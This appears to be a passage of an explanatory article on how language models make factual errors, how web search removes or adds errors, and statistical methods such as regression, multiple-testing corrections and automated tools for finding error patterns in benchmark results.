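In the SimpleQA experiment, checking for agreement raised the share of GPT-5's answers that were right from 53% to 75%. The share rose from 72% to 87% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 51% to 71% for Grok 4, but only from 55% to 63% for Claude Opus 4.5. Claude had already declined about a third of the questions, which may have removed many of the cases the check would otherwise have caught.

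### Which errors slip through?

These results don't cover recently changed facts, because SimpleQA's questions had to have answers that stay the same. A model that repeatedly names a former minister would pass the agreement check. Elbadry and colleagues found that methods based on uncertainty are also poor at separating changed facts from unchanged ones. Refusals can be a useful warning for events after the training data ends, but some models refuse far more readily than others, and a model is less likely to refuse if it has learned an older answer.

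Checking whether answers agree should work better for exact answers, at least when a model doesn't know the answer and guesses evenly among the possibilities. Two random guesses at a birthday match only once in 365 times, while two random answers to a yes-or-no question match half the time. In practice, guesses are less evenly spread, because round numbers and common figures come up more often. The check also needs a rule for numbers that nearly match. Treating 310 and 320 inhabitants as different will discard some good estimates, but treating them as the same may mean accepting two wrong figures.

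In specialist subjects, invented references and dates often vary between attempts, but Churilov found 104 invented package names that five different models all produced. Comparing the models' answers wouldn't have exposed those names as false, even though the comparison would have included models from different companies.

A microbiology test shows how much models differ in recognising when they lack the information to answer. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on 200 invented microbe names and explicitly allowed them to answer "NA" for unknown species. The share of these names that a model treated as real ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5 nano to 92% for Llama 3.2 3B. A model that always answered "NA" would have scored perfectly, so this part of the test doesn't show whether a model can tell real microbes from invented ones.

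GPT-5 correctly answered "NA" for 97.5% of the invented microbes. On AA-Omniscience, which also allowed it to decline, it gave a wrong answer to 81% of the questions it failed to answer correctly. The prompts and subjects differ, but a likely reason it did worse there is that a made-up name matches little in the training text, while a real statute or software library is familiar even if the model never learned the detail being asked about. If so, a model's warnings are least reliable for subjects it partly knows.

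No published comparison seems to test all three signals on the same 2026 models and break down the results by recency, field and type of answer. A signal that works well on guessed birthdays may fail on outdated office-holders, and a single AUROC or ECE for a whole test would not show that difference.

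## Which of these errors does web search remove?

With a search tool, a model can look up facts that it never learned or that have changed since its training. In some tests, this removes more than half of the errors. But search also adds new causes of error, because the model can go wrong in deciding whether to search, writing the query or using the results.

*Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) studied these steps in four models, and its revised version gives results from August 2026. The models answered 783 questions about facts from before their cutoffs, once without web search and once with it available. With search available, they also answered 288 questions about facts that had changed since the cutoffs, such as who currently runs a company. They could search at most twice per question, and the prompt didn't encourage searching.

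| Model | Older facts, no search | Older facts, own search | Changed facts, own search | Changed facts, separate Google search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 52% | 85% | 68% | 88% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41% | 75% | 61% | 85% |
| GPT-5 | 76% | 91% | 71% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73% | 87% | 66% | 88% |

Search reduced errors on older facts by 51% to 68%. The changed facts have no closed-book scores because a model without search couldn't know the new answers. Some of the paper's figures conflict, so the results are best treated as approximate. In the table, GPT-5 got 76% of the older questions right without search, but the paper's counts of answers that changed with search imply at most 47%.

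### Where a searched answer goes wrong

The model first has to decide to search. The four models searched for 88% to 94% of the questions about changed facts, which contained words such as "currently" that hinted the answer might be new. They were wrong every time they didn't search. These missed searches account for about 36 of GPT-5 mini's 91 wrong answers and 23 of GPT-5's 82. Models probably miss more searches when a question contains no such hint. Phukan and colleagues found, for instance, that models with web search often overlook a change that the user hasn't asked about.

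The next step is writing the query. When asked who ran the Open Knowledge Foundation in 2016, a model searched for "OKF CEO" without the year and answered Renata Avila instead of Pavel Richter.

Even with a good query, a model can rely on an outdated page. One model searched for "Mozambique president in 1996", relied on a *New York Times* article from 1975, and named Samora Machel, the country's first president. The correct answer was Joaquim Chissano.

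Finally, the model has to use the page correctly. When asked about the latest Summer Olympics, one model found a list of host cities that included Paris in 2024, but it answered Tokyo.

Two annotators sorted a sample of failed searches into these last three types. On older facts, bad queries caused 50% to 60% of the failures, poor sources 23% to 40%, and misuse of a good source 11% to 17%. On changed facts, poor sources were about as common as bad queries. (This comparison excludes GPT-5, whose percentages for changed facts add up to 107%.) Most pages about a changed fact were written before the change, so a search engine has many outdated pages to return.

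The last column of the table gives the results when the models no longer controlled the search. Kale ran a Google search for every question, had the same model summarise the titles and short extracts of the top two results, and gave it the summary to answer from. GPT-5's accuracy rose by about 20 points, although it had failed to search for only 8% of the questions when it controlled the search. Better queries or better results must therefore explain much of the gain. The experiment can't separate the two, because the search engine may also have been different.

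A second search didn't seem to help much. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 76% of the changed facts after one search but on only 27% after two. Kale also found that models did best on older facts when they didn't search, and suggests that unnecessary searches can do harm. But a model is more likely to search, and to search again, when a question is difficult, so the lower scores may only reflect harder questions.

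How much a model gains from web search also depends on how well it uses it. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) tested two small models on French trivia questions with and without the search engine DuckDuckGo. Search raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 51% to 63%, and the newer Qwen3.5-9B's from 47% to 79%.

### Two hundred questions, three runs

A researcher can find where the failures occur by asking a model the same questions in three ways. First, the model answers from memory. Second, it uses its own search, and the researcher saves its queries and the pages it opens. Third, the researcher turns search off and supplies a passage that contains the answer. Suppose the results for 200 questions are as follows.

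| Run | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Closed-book | 80 |
| Own search | 30 |
| Right passage supplied | 10 |

In the third run, the model made 10 errors even when given the passage containing the answer, so about 10 errors come from misreading. When it had to find the passage itself, it made 20 more, so about 20 come from failing to find the right passage. The saved queries and pages show how many of those 20 happened because the model didn't search, wrote a bad query or got bad pages.

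Search reduced the total by 50, but it may also have introduced new errors. For example, it might have corrected 56 of the 80 wrong answers and spoiled 6 of the 120 right ones, which leaves 24 + 6 = 30 wrong. These 6 need a separate count because the remedy for them may be to search less or to check the pages more carefully. In Kale's test, Claude Haiku 4.5 used search on 681 of the older questions. Search corrected 295 answers, left 143 wrong and spoiled 33 right ones, a ratio of about nine corrections to each new error.

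The split between finding and reading is approximate. A model might misread the supplied passage but find a clearer page on its own, so the 10 reading errors may not all be among the 30 from the second run. Some of those 10 errors may also come from faulty questions or reference answers. A single relevant passage is easier to read than several long pages that disagree, so the third run probably understates how often the model misreads real search results. The researcher should also repeat each run to see how many answers change by chance.

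*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) asked models to rate 6,137 political claims that the American fact-checking site PolitiFact had already rated. GPT-4o Search, an older OpenAI model with web search, matched 77% of PolitiFact's ratings on its own and 92% when the researchers also gave it curated context. So of its 23 errors per 100 claims, about 15 came from finding the evidence and 8 from using it. For the smaller GPT-4o mini Search, about 23 errors per 100 claims came from finding the evidence and 16 from using it. PolitiFact's ratings include "half true" and "mostly false", so some of the remaining errors may be differences in judgement.

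*CommunityFact* (2026) compares the answers models give directly, after an unrestricted web search, and after a search that starts from suggested links. The links come from Community Notes, which are corrections that users write for posts on X.

### Questions about today's news

Recent events are the clearest case for search, because the answer can't be in the model's training data. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots on 2,100 questions over two weeks in February 2026. Each day, a language model wrote multiple-choice questions with five options from that day's BBC articles in six languages. Accuracy was 95.6% for Gemini 3 Flash, 95.0% for Grok 4, 85.0% for GPT-5 and 69.0% for the older GPT-4o mini.

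The researchers also ran chatbots without search on the questions from the BBC's American and Canadian service. They scored 51% to 61%, against 89% to 97% with search. Grok 4 improved the most with search, from about 12 wrong answers out of 25 daily questions to fewer than one. Guessing would score 20%, so even without search the chatbots could often infer the right option from what they already knew about the people and places in the news.

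On one day in April, the chatbots got 87% of the multiple-choice questions right but only about 71% of the same questions when they had to write the answers themselves. Even with search, they got roughly three in ten of these open questions wrong, although the BBC is a prominent source and the prompts gave the date.

Three language models sorted the 1,497 errors from the main test by cause. In 38.8% of cases the chatbot had found nothing relevant enough, and in 32.7% it had found a page on the right topic but with different details. It had misread the right page in only 3.3%. All three models agreed on just 54.5% of the errors, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the chatbot clearly had more trouble finding the right page than reading it, which matches Kale's results.

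Chatbots also can't use some pages. The BBC restricts automated copying of its site, and three of the six chatbots cited it in at most 0.2% of their answers. They had to find the same details elsewhere. That may be harder in some languages, since all six chatbots did worst in Hindi, averaging 79% compared with 89% to 91% in the other languages. For Hindi questions, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. The researchers sent every question from servers in the United States, so the searches may have returned more English pages than a user in India would get.

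An earlier study by journalists had less favourable results. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC on *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries marked more than 3,000 answers by ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to questions about the news. According to Castanet's *AI chatbots make mistakes with news content nearly half of the time*, the journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, serious sourcing problems in 31% and major inaccuracies in 20%.

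The 45% therefore includes more than false answers. Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025) reports that 76% of Gemini's answers had significant problems, compared with 30% to 37% for the other three, mainly because Gemini often gave wrong sources or none. The 20% with major inaccuracies is closer to what Suzgun and colleagues measured. It includes outdated answers, and Tech Brew mentions that the assistants had trouble keeping up with European leaders and the new pope. The EBU study did not test the assistants without search, so it shows how often they still failed with it but not how many errors it removed.

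Later work has found similar problems. Markowska's *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (2026) describes a Polish repeat of the study, presented in January 2026, with results close to those from other countries. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, covers 22 questions that the charity's staff put to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Answers to many of the questions were reliable, but the chatbots sometimes presented old policies or figures as current.

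Whether search helps may also depend on how quickly the answer changes. FreshQA, an early test of search, separates never-changing, slow-changing and fast-changing facts. *Search From the Start* (2026) used it, with answers updated in April 2026, to test a 400-million-parameter model that had learned to search during pretraining. The model got 35% of the never-changing facts right, compared with 9% for a standard model of the same size without search. On fast-changing facts, the scores were 9% and 6%, a difference well within the margin of error. The model is far too small to represent current chatbots, but the comparison would be worth repeating with larger ones.

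### Few pages to learn from, few pages to find

Search should be especially useful for specialist facts that a model never learned, as long as someone has put them online. In *LongTailQA*, Xion, Hadler and colleagues (2026) tested language models on questions about little-known subjects, after clarifying ambiguous names. They report that models with retrieval do better than models working from memory, and that models are highly accurate when given exactly the right information. Fetching more documents didn't by itself improve the results. For these subjects too, the main difficulty seems to be finding the right document and leaving out the others.

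If a model hasn't learned a fact because little has been written about it, a search engine may also fail to find it. In the news test, searches that found nothing relevant tended to be about very local details or little-known people and organisations. The Hindi questions that failed this way were often about incidents in villages or statements by people whom the English-language press hardly covers.

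In the German legal test by Prior and colleagues, ordinary web search helped less than provisions filtered by date, possibly because few of the many pages online have the right version of a statute. In medicine, the effect of search tools on the accuracy of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on current and historical guidelines ranged from a loss of 3.15 points to a gain of 14.14.

These results come from different models and kinds of retrieval, so they don't show whether search narrows the gap between famous and obscure subjects. Cheng and colleagues deliberately included little-known subjects in the search questions of the FACTS Leaderboard, but they used different questions for the closed-book test. To measure how search affects the gap, researchers would still need to test current models on both popular and rare subjects in all three runs.

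### A real figure for the wrong question

When a model has to give an exact number, search can replace a guess with a published figure, but that figure may measure something slightly different. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes a question about the share of Indians among the world's merchant sailors. The BBC's Hindi article put it at 7%. A chatbot found an English-language industry site that gave 10–12%, and answered 10%.

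Suzgun and colleagues saw similar mix-ups between crude oil imports and total imports, and between the number of male cricketers and the total number of participants. These errors are harder to notice than an invented number, especially when the chatbot links to the page.

Unit conversions and rounding also cause problems. One BBC article gave the length of the border between India and Bangladesh as 2,500 miles, which is about 4,023 kilometres. The test marked the usual figure of 4,096 kilometres wrong, although it was arguably better than the reference answer. In another case, a model rounded 35.76 kilometres to 40, losing precision that the page had provided.

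No one seems to have compared the same models with and without search and published separate scores for names, dates and other numbers. Search probably helps a great deal with birthdays and other fixed figures that many pages repeat correctly. It may help less with statistics that agencies revise or that have several definitions.

### When memory and the page disagree

A model may find the right page and still answer from memory. Suzgun and colleagues attributed 8.2% of the errors in their news test to chatbots relying on their own reasoning or earlier beliefs instead of the evidence. The share was 21.2% for Gemini 3 Pro and 6% to 10% for the others. But Gemini 3 Pro made only about 130 errors in 2,100 questions, so errors of this kind made up a little over 1% of its answers. Walters and colleagues saw the same error when they asked about footballers' clubs.

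A model can also make the opposite error and abandon a correct answer from memory because of a bad page. Of the answers that Claude Haiku 4.5 had right from memory and then searched for, 33 (about 14%) were marked wrong after the search. Bad pages may explain these, but some may have another cause, such as chance variation or a new wording that Kale's exact-match grading didn't accept.

Pages can also conflict with each other. Guan and colleagues describe a case in which a model found the right medical guideline but still chose the wrong treatment. The researchers think that other documents, added by a second search tool, interfered with the guideline.

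A model that always follows the page it finds will repeat outdated or false claims, while one that always follows its memory gains nothing from search. To measure how well a model chooses between them, a researcher could supply correct pages for facts it gets wrong and altered pages for facts it knows, then count how often it follows the page in each group. A good model would use clues such as the page's date and publisher to follow the correct pages much more often than the altered ones.

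A false statement in the user's question can be just as misleading. Suzgun and colleagues changed one detail in each of 100 news questions, for example by attributing a figure to the wrong organisation. Four chatbots had scored 88% to 96% on ordinary questions, but their accuracy on the altered ones ranged from 19% for GPT-5 to 70% for Grok 4. The researchers designed these questions to mislead, so ordinary users' mistakes would probably lower accuracy less.

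Search can also make a model more likely to answer a question that has no answer. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that search improved accuracy on questions with an answer but made models worse at abstaining on questions without one. Irrelevant results worsened this problem, while results with evidence against an answer made models abstain more often.

Kale reports that the models' stated confidence also became less reliable with search. On older facts, the expected calibration error rose from 10 to 17 percentage points for GPT-5 and from 8 to 21 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Kale attributes this to overconfidence, but that can't be the whole explanation if the figures cover all 783 questions. GPT-5 was right 91% of the time with search, so even complete certainty about every answer would have put its confidence only 9 points too high.

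## How can an error pattern be found and tested?

Suppose a user notices that a model often gets recent facts wrong. The cause may be that the facts are recent, that they are obscure, or that a few questions happened to be hard. To find out, a researcher has to label a large set of questions, ask the model each one several times, and grade the answers. The researcher must then compare error rates across groups of questions, fit a regression that accounts for all the labels, and check that the result holds on new questions.

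### Labels before answers

Each question needs at least four labels: the date of the event or of the fact's last change, a measure of the subject's rarity, the field, and the type of answer, such as a name, date or number. Assigning them before looking at any answers is safest, because the errors then can't influence the labels. *CRAG* (2024), a test of question answering with search, comes close to this design. Its 4,409 questions cover five fields and eight question types. The subjects range from popular to obscure, and the answers change over periods ranging from seconds to years.

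Rarity is the hardest property to label because most developers keep their training text secret. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) used page views instead, choosing 300 of the most-viewed and 300 of the least-viewed Wikipedia articles. Each article also had to be longer than 1,000 words, so even the least-viewed subjects have a fair amount of text about them.

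Every question needs a label for each trait being tested, such as how new the fact is and how well known it is. *MINTQA*, by He, Hu and colleagues, provides 10,479 questions for comparing old and new knowledge and 17,887 for comparing popular and obscure knowledge. If a question about new knowledge has no popularity label, nobody can tell whether a model missed it because the fact was new or because it was obscure.

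The researcher then asks every question several times, each time in a new conversation, and grades the answers by rules set in advance. The rules cover how close a number has to be and whether "I don't know" counts as an error.

### Recent, or just rare?

Comparing slices of a test can mislead. In an imaginary test of 1,000 questions, a model gets 10% of the questions about common facts wrong and 50% of those about rare facts, whatever their date. The older questions are mostly about common facts and the recent ones mostly about rare facts, so the model has a higher error rate on recent questions even though the date itself makes no difference.

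| | Common facts | Rare facts | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 40 of 400 wrong (10%) | 50 of 100 wrong (50%) | 90 of 500 wrong (18%) |
| Recent | 10 of 100 wrong (10%) | 200 of 400 wrong (50%) | 210 of 500 wrong (42%) |

Overall, recent questions have an error rate 24 percentage points higher than older ones. But among questions about common facts, recent and older ones have the same error rate, and the same holds among questions about rare facts. The whole difference arises because more of the recent questions are about rare facts. Rarity is a confounder here, meaning it is related to both recency and errors and so makes them look connected.

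This kind of comparison depends on accurate labels. Suppose the rarity label is wrong for a random fifth of the questions. Among the questions labelled common, the model would get about 12% of the older ones and 30% of the recent ones wrong. Among those labelled rare, the figures would be 30% and 48%. Recency would seem to add almost 18 points in both groups, even though it still has no effect. Page views are only a rough guide to how much training text covers a subject, so adjusting for them probably removes only part of the confounding.

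Adjusting for rarity can also remove some of the effect of recency. Recent facts are often rare because people have had little time to write about them. If the label counts documents in the training data, the adjusted figure shows only whether recency matters beyond its effect on the amount of text. A developer deciding whether to collect more text would want to know this, but a user deciding which answers to check needs the unadjusted 42%, provided the test's mix of questions matches the user's.

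A test can avoid some of these problems by asking the same question about different subjects. *ComparisonQA* (2024) points out that earlier tests asked different questions about common and rare subjects, so the questions may also have differed in difficulty. It asks the model the same question about a common subject and a rare one. To test the effect of recency, a researcher could ask a model who runs each of several hundred companies of similar size, some of which changed their chief executive last month and others five years ago.

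### All the labels in one equation

A table works for two labels, but with four it soon has too few questions in each cell. Logistic regression estimates the effects of several labels together. It uses the odds of an error, which are the probability of an error divided by the probability of no error:

log(odds of an error) = b₀ + b₁ × recent + b₂ × rare + b₃ × recent × rare

"Recent" and "rare" are 1 if the label applies and 0 if it doesn't. In the imaginary test, the odds of an error on older common facts are 0.1 ÷ 0.9 = 0.11, so b₀ is the natural logarithm of that, −2.20. The odds for older rare facts are 1, whose logarithm is 0, so b₂ is 2.20. Both b₁ and b₃ are zero because recency makes no difference. If the researcher left rarity out of the equation, b₁ would be 1.19, and the odds of an error would appear 3.3 times as high for recent questions.

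The last term is an interaction, which tests whether recency has a different effect on rare facts than on common ones. The answer depends on whether the effect is measured in percentage points or in odds. Suppose recency raises the error rate from 10% to 20% for common facts and from 50% to 69% for rare ones. The increase is 10 points for common facts and 19 for rare ones, but the odds of an error rise by a factor of about 2.25 in both cases, so b₃ is close to zero. Reporting the error rates as well as the coefficients is therefore useful.

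The full equation also has terms for the field, the type of answer and the interactions between labels. Three periods, three levels of rarity, six fields and four types of answer make 216 combinations, so 1,000 questions would leave fewer than five for each on average. That is enough to estimate the effects of all four labels and a few interactions chosen in advance, such as recency with rarity. If it is unclear when "recent" should begin, a changepoint analysis can suggest a date.

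Repeated answers need a term of their own, because some questions are harder than others for reasons that no label covers. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025), which studies how properties of a model's reasoning relate to correct answers, uses this equation:

log(odds of a correct answer) = β₀ + β₁ × m + u(question)

Here m is the property being studied and u adjusts for how easy each question is. The adjustments are assumed to follow a bell curve. This assumption is necessary when the property is a label such as "recent", which is the same for every answer to a question. Without it, the adjustments would account for every difference between slices and leave nothing for the label to explain.

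*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the American standards institute NIST, recommends this family of models for benchmark results in general. These statistical models also estimate how difficult each question is and how much of the variation in scores comes from each source. Britain's AI Security Institute has developed a similar framework, HiBayES, for data with several levels, such as repeated answers to questions grouped into subdomains and domains. The AI Security Institute warns that ignoring these levels can lead to overestimating or underestimating a language model's abilities.

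### Fifty questions and forty-two topics

If a model gets a proportion p of n questions wrong, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n).

If a model gets 30% of 50 questions wrong, the margin of error is about 13 points, so the true error rate could plausibly be from 17% to 43%. The margin for the difference between two slices of that size and error rate is about 18 points. A researcher needs about 350 questions in each slice to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 30% and 40%.

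Asking 500 different questions gives a narrower margin of error than asking 50 questions ten times each. If the model is either always right or always wrong on each question, the nine extra answers add no information about the slice. Using n = 500 in the formula would then give a margin of 4 points when the correct margin is 13. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing models, cites research by Miller in which standard errors that allow for repeated answers are more than three times as large as the ones researchers typically report. Repeating questions is still useful for telling guesses from consistent errors.

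Testing many slices of the data creates false alarms. Suppose a researcher tests 42 topics, the number in AA-Omniscience, and calls a result significant if it would occur less than 5% of the time by chance. Even if no topic is harder than the others, about two will appear to be (42 × 0.05 = 2.1). If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 88%.

The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each topic's p-value has to fall below 0.12%. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the topic were no harder than the rest. The correction keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5% but misses many real differences. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient. It sorts the topics by p-value and compares the smallest with 0.12%, the next with 0.24%, the next with 0.36%, and so on. It reports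 every topic up to the last one that falls below its threshold. If the three smallest p-values are 0.04%, 0.20% and 0.30% and the others are large, Bonferroni reports one topic and Benjamini–Hochberg reports three. On average, no more than about 5% of the topics that Benjamini–Hochberg reports should be false alarms.

The topics with the highest measured error rates also tend to look worse than they are. If the true error rate is 30% on all 42 topics, and each has 50 questions, the worst topic will typically have a measured error rate of about 44%. On a new set of questions, its rate would probably fall back towards 30%. The public part of AA-Omniscience's first version had only about 14 questions per topic, which gives a margin of error of 24 points, so the measured rate for its worst topic would be even less reliable.

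New questions are therefore the best test of a pattern. The researcher writes down which group of questions the model should do worse on and by roughly how much, collects enough new questions to detect that difference, and runs the same analysis once. If three topics stood out in the first round, chance alone would produce about 0.15 false alarms on average in the second.

### Letting software look for the slices

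Preset labels can only reveal patterns that someone thought of beforehand. To find others, software can convert each question into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists, and then look for clusters of questions with high error rates. A simpler method is to show a language model all the questions that another model got wrong and ask what they have in common.

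Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, tested such methods on exam questions and school mathematics problems that already had labels for subject or skill. They described each group by two numbers:

coverage = wrong answers in the group ÷ all wrong answers

error ratio = wrong answers in the group ÷ right answers in the group

A group counted as a known weakness if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning the model got at least a third of its questions wrong. On the mathematics problems, GPT-4o had one such group, which accounted for 11.2% of its errors. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo had five, which together accounted for 37.6% of its errors.

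The researchers then hid the labels and had a language model score how well each method's descriptions matched the known weaknesses, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). Across seven combinations of model and test, prompting GPT-4o with only the wrong answers scored 2.9 to 4.5, while a method that clustered embeddings scored 2.4 to 3.1. A third method, which compared the wrong answers with the right ones, did worse than the GPT-4o prompt in six of the seven cases. This is surprising because a list of errors alone doesn't show whether a theme is more common among the errors than in the test as a whole. But the score measures only how well a method recovers the known weaknesses and doesn't penalise false ones, so it may favour methods that describe many plausible themes.

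A large group can also have many errors because of confounding. In the imaginary test, recent questions have a coverage of 70% and an error ratio of 0.72, so they would count as a weakness even though recency has no effect. Groups that software finds need the same regression and confirmation as groups that people propose.

Some errors are much more concentrated than this. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) used simple text filters to catch errors in outputs that must follow a strict format. For a Qwen model writing code in MLIR, a language for building compilers, the best three of 20 filters caught 51.7% of the errors. One filter that looked for three undefined operations caught 35.0%. Errors about birthdays or court decisions share fewer patterns in their text, so simple filters would probably catch fewer of them.

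### A tree of skills, checked on new questions

*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) organises questions into a tree instead of a single set of clusters. A language model describes the skill each question requires, and software groups questions whose descriptions have similar embeddings. The software then divides each group into smaller ones until every question has its own branch, and a language model describes each group. On a mathematics test, GPT-4o mini correctly answered 75.1% of the questions about combinations and arrangements but only 49.1% of those that applied trigonometry to geometric relationships.

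To find weaknesses, the method starts with the whole test and works down the tree. In each group, it tests whether the model's accuracy is significantly below a threshold the user chooses. Suppose the threshold is 70% and the model gets 28 of the 50 questions in a group right. If its true accuracy were 70%, it would get 28 or fewer right only about 2.5% of the time, so the group counts as weak. The method reports a group only if all its sufficiently large subgroups are also weak. Otherwise it might report algebra as a whole when the model is weak only in abstract algebra.

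The method runs many such tests without correcting for their number, so some of the weaknesses it reports could be false alarms. Zeng and colleagues leave users to allow for this when they choose the threshold. To check for false alarms, the researchers built trees from one part of each benchmark and used them to sort the remaining questions. Accuracy on these new questions was generally below the threshold in the groups identified as weak and above it in those identified as strong. The result also held when they built the tree from one mathematics test and took the new questions from another.

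This is better evidence than a list of plausible clusters, but it pools the new questions from all the weak groups, so a few false alarms could go unnoticed among many real weaknesses. The benchmarks cover mathematics, programming, exam questions and everyday chats, so the method still needs testing on questions that vary in recency and rarity.

The researchers also created artificial test results with ten weaknesses they had chosen. For most list lengths, EvalTree matched these weaknesses better than the best results of two earlier methods. Artificial results are useful here because nobody knows all of a real model's weaknesses.

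### Questions written to find errors

Other methods write new questions as they go and concentrate on areas where the model has already failed. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeLLM*, start with questions from an existing benchmark. A language model with web search and a programming tool then writes either a variation on an earlier question or a question on a new topic, and works out the correct answer. To decide which earlier question to build on, the software calculates a priority for each:

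priority = failures ÷ attempts + β × √(ln(total attempts) ÷ attempts)

The first part is higher for questions whose variations have often produced failures, and the second is higher for questions the software has rarely tried. Suppose β is 0.5, and the software has tried one question ten times with six failures and another twice with one failure. Their priorities are 0.85 and 1.06, so the software tries the second question next, although that question has a lower failure rate.

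Clustering the failed questions by topic alone would group different kinds of mistakes together. ProbeLLM therefore adds a short description of the error to each failed question before computing the embedding. When it asks a language model to describe a cluster, it includes examples from the cluster's edge, paired with similar questions that the tested model got right, so that the description shows where the weakness stops.

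Even so, for the five models with published figures, 32% to 51% of the failures fell outside every cluster. ProbeLLM left 37% of Llama-3.1-8B's failures unclustered, compared with 61% and 77% for two earlier methods. Huang and colleagues report that the clusters remained stable under different settings and that human reviewers found them coherent. But this doesn't show that a model is unusually weak on a cluster's theme, since the search focused on finding failures there.

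For the same reason, the error rates are not typical. The twelve models got 31% to 90% of the questions wrong, depending on the model and the starting benchmark. *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base* (Song, Ding and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the error rate depends on the search method. Its method generates multiple-choice questions about random Wikipedia paragraphs, then looks for other paragraphs similar to those on which the model did badly. Eight models got an average of 38% of these questions wrong, compared with 30% for questions from AutoBencher, another automatic method that draws on Wikipedia. For DeepSeek-V3, the rates were 42% and 26%.

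These searches are a good source of hypotheses. One isolated cluster that Huang and colleagues found concerns hyperfine splitting, a topic in atomic physics. To test whether a model is weak there, a researcher could compare its error rates on random samples of questions from a textbook chapter on the topic and from neighbouring chapters.

### When the test is wrong

Sometimes a model's poor results on one group of prompts come from a problem with the test. Zeng and colleagues applied EvalTree to Chatbot Arena, where people choose between replies from two models. In a group of requests about sensitive communication, GPT-4 ranked well below Alpaca 13B, a much weaker model. Many of these requests were toxic, and voters tended to prefer models that complied with them.

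Ambiguous names cause a similar problem in factual tests. Xion and colleagues found that in three popular question sets, PopQA, WITQA and EntityQA, 8% to 30% of the questions about little-known subjects used names that more than one subject shares. Clarifying the names improved accuracy by up to 24.7%. Suppose a model would otherwise get 10% of all questions wrong, but 30% of the questions about little-known subjects have ambiguous names, and the model picks the wrong namesake in half of those. Its error rate on little-known subjects would rise to 23.5%, so it would seem to know less about them than about well-known subjects even if it knew just as much.

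Outdated answer keys have the same effect on recent facts. If a minister is replaced after the researchers write the key, the grader will mark a model with newer training data wrong for naming the new minister and give an older model a point for naming the former one. Researchers would prevent this by recording the period for which each answer is valid and checking the key again on the day of the test.

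A grading model also has a knowledge cutoff. Usually it only has to compare the model's answer with a reference answer, but this can still require knowledge. For example, if a company changed its name after the grader's cutoff, the grader may not recognise that both names refer to the same company. How often this happens is unclear, but even modest errors would matter. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on both older and recent facts, and the grader rejects 2% of the correct answers about older facts and 15% of those about recent ones. The measured accuracy would be about 88% on older facts and 77% on recent ones.

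A grader can agree with human reviewers overall and still misjudge answers about recent events, because most questions may be about older facts. *Skewed Score* (2025) describes a regression with terms for each combination of grader and question, which show whether a grader is unusually strict or lenient on particular questions. Replacing these with terms for each combination of grader and recency would test whether a grader's knowledge cutoff affects its marking, if graders with different cutoffs marked the same answers.

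People without the right background may miss errors in specialist answers. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, had scientists assess answers about their own papers. One answer described the first trial of a set of microphones, and the developer who reviewed it noticed that it left out crucial information and got the order of the tests wrong. From 68 answers, the researchers and scientists drew up a list of 20 kinds of error in seven categories. Ten other scientists then tried the list, and it seemed to help them notice invented details and citation errors that they had overlooked. If experts grade only the specialist answers, though, those answers may appear to have more errors simply because experts find more.

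Selecting questions because models fail them, as with SimpleQA, can hide a real pattern. Suppose a model always gives the same answer to a question and gets 10% of the common questions and 50% of the rare ones wrong. If the test's makers keep only the questions it gets wrong, its error rate becomes 100% in both groups and the difference disappears. Other models may also look better than this one only because the makers didn't choose questions that those models failed. A random sample of the questions from before the selection gives a fairer comparison.

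### The same fact in a short and a long answer

Tests usually ask for one fact at a time, but users often ask for several at once. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues compared these two ways of asking, using 3,000 facts about their 600 Wikipedia subjects. They asked for each fact separately, then asked one longer question per subject that called for all five of its facts. They tested 16 open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the answers, and its grades matched a human reviewer's on 92.0% of the short answers and 94.8% of the long ones.

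Almost all the models were more accurate when they gave short answers. In the long answers, accuracy fell from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth. Some of this decline may have occurred because the model that wrote the questions tended to put better-known facts first. Comparing short-answer accuracy on the same first and fifth facts would show how much. Shuffling the order of the facts would be an even better check.

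For most models, the short and long answers were either both right or both wrong for 73% to 78% of the facts. Some of this agreement would be expected by chance, since two unrelated answers that are each right 40% of the time would match 52% of the time. Every model got more facts wrong both times than right both times. A fact that a model gets right only in the short answer is evidence of a recall problem, which knowledge profiling could examine further.

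Errors also came in runs. The next fact was correct 57% of the time after four correct facts in a row, 30% after a wrong fact, and 24% after three wrong facts in a row. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues interpret this as momentum, in which one error makes the next more likely. But differences between subjects would produce the same runs. A model that gets four facts about a famous battle right is probably accurate about that battle in general, so it is likely to get the fifth right too. A regression that adjusts for each subject would help separate the two explanations.

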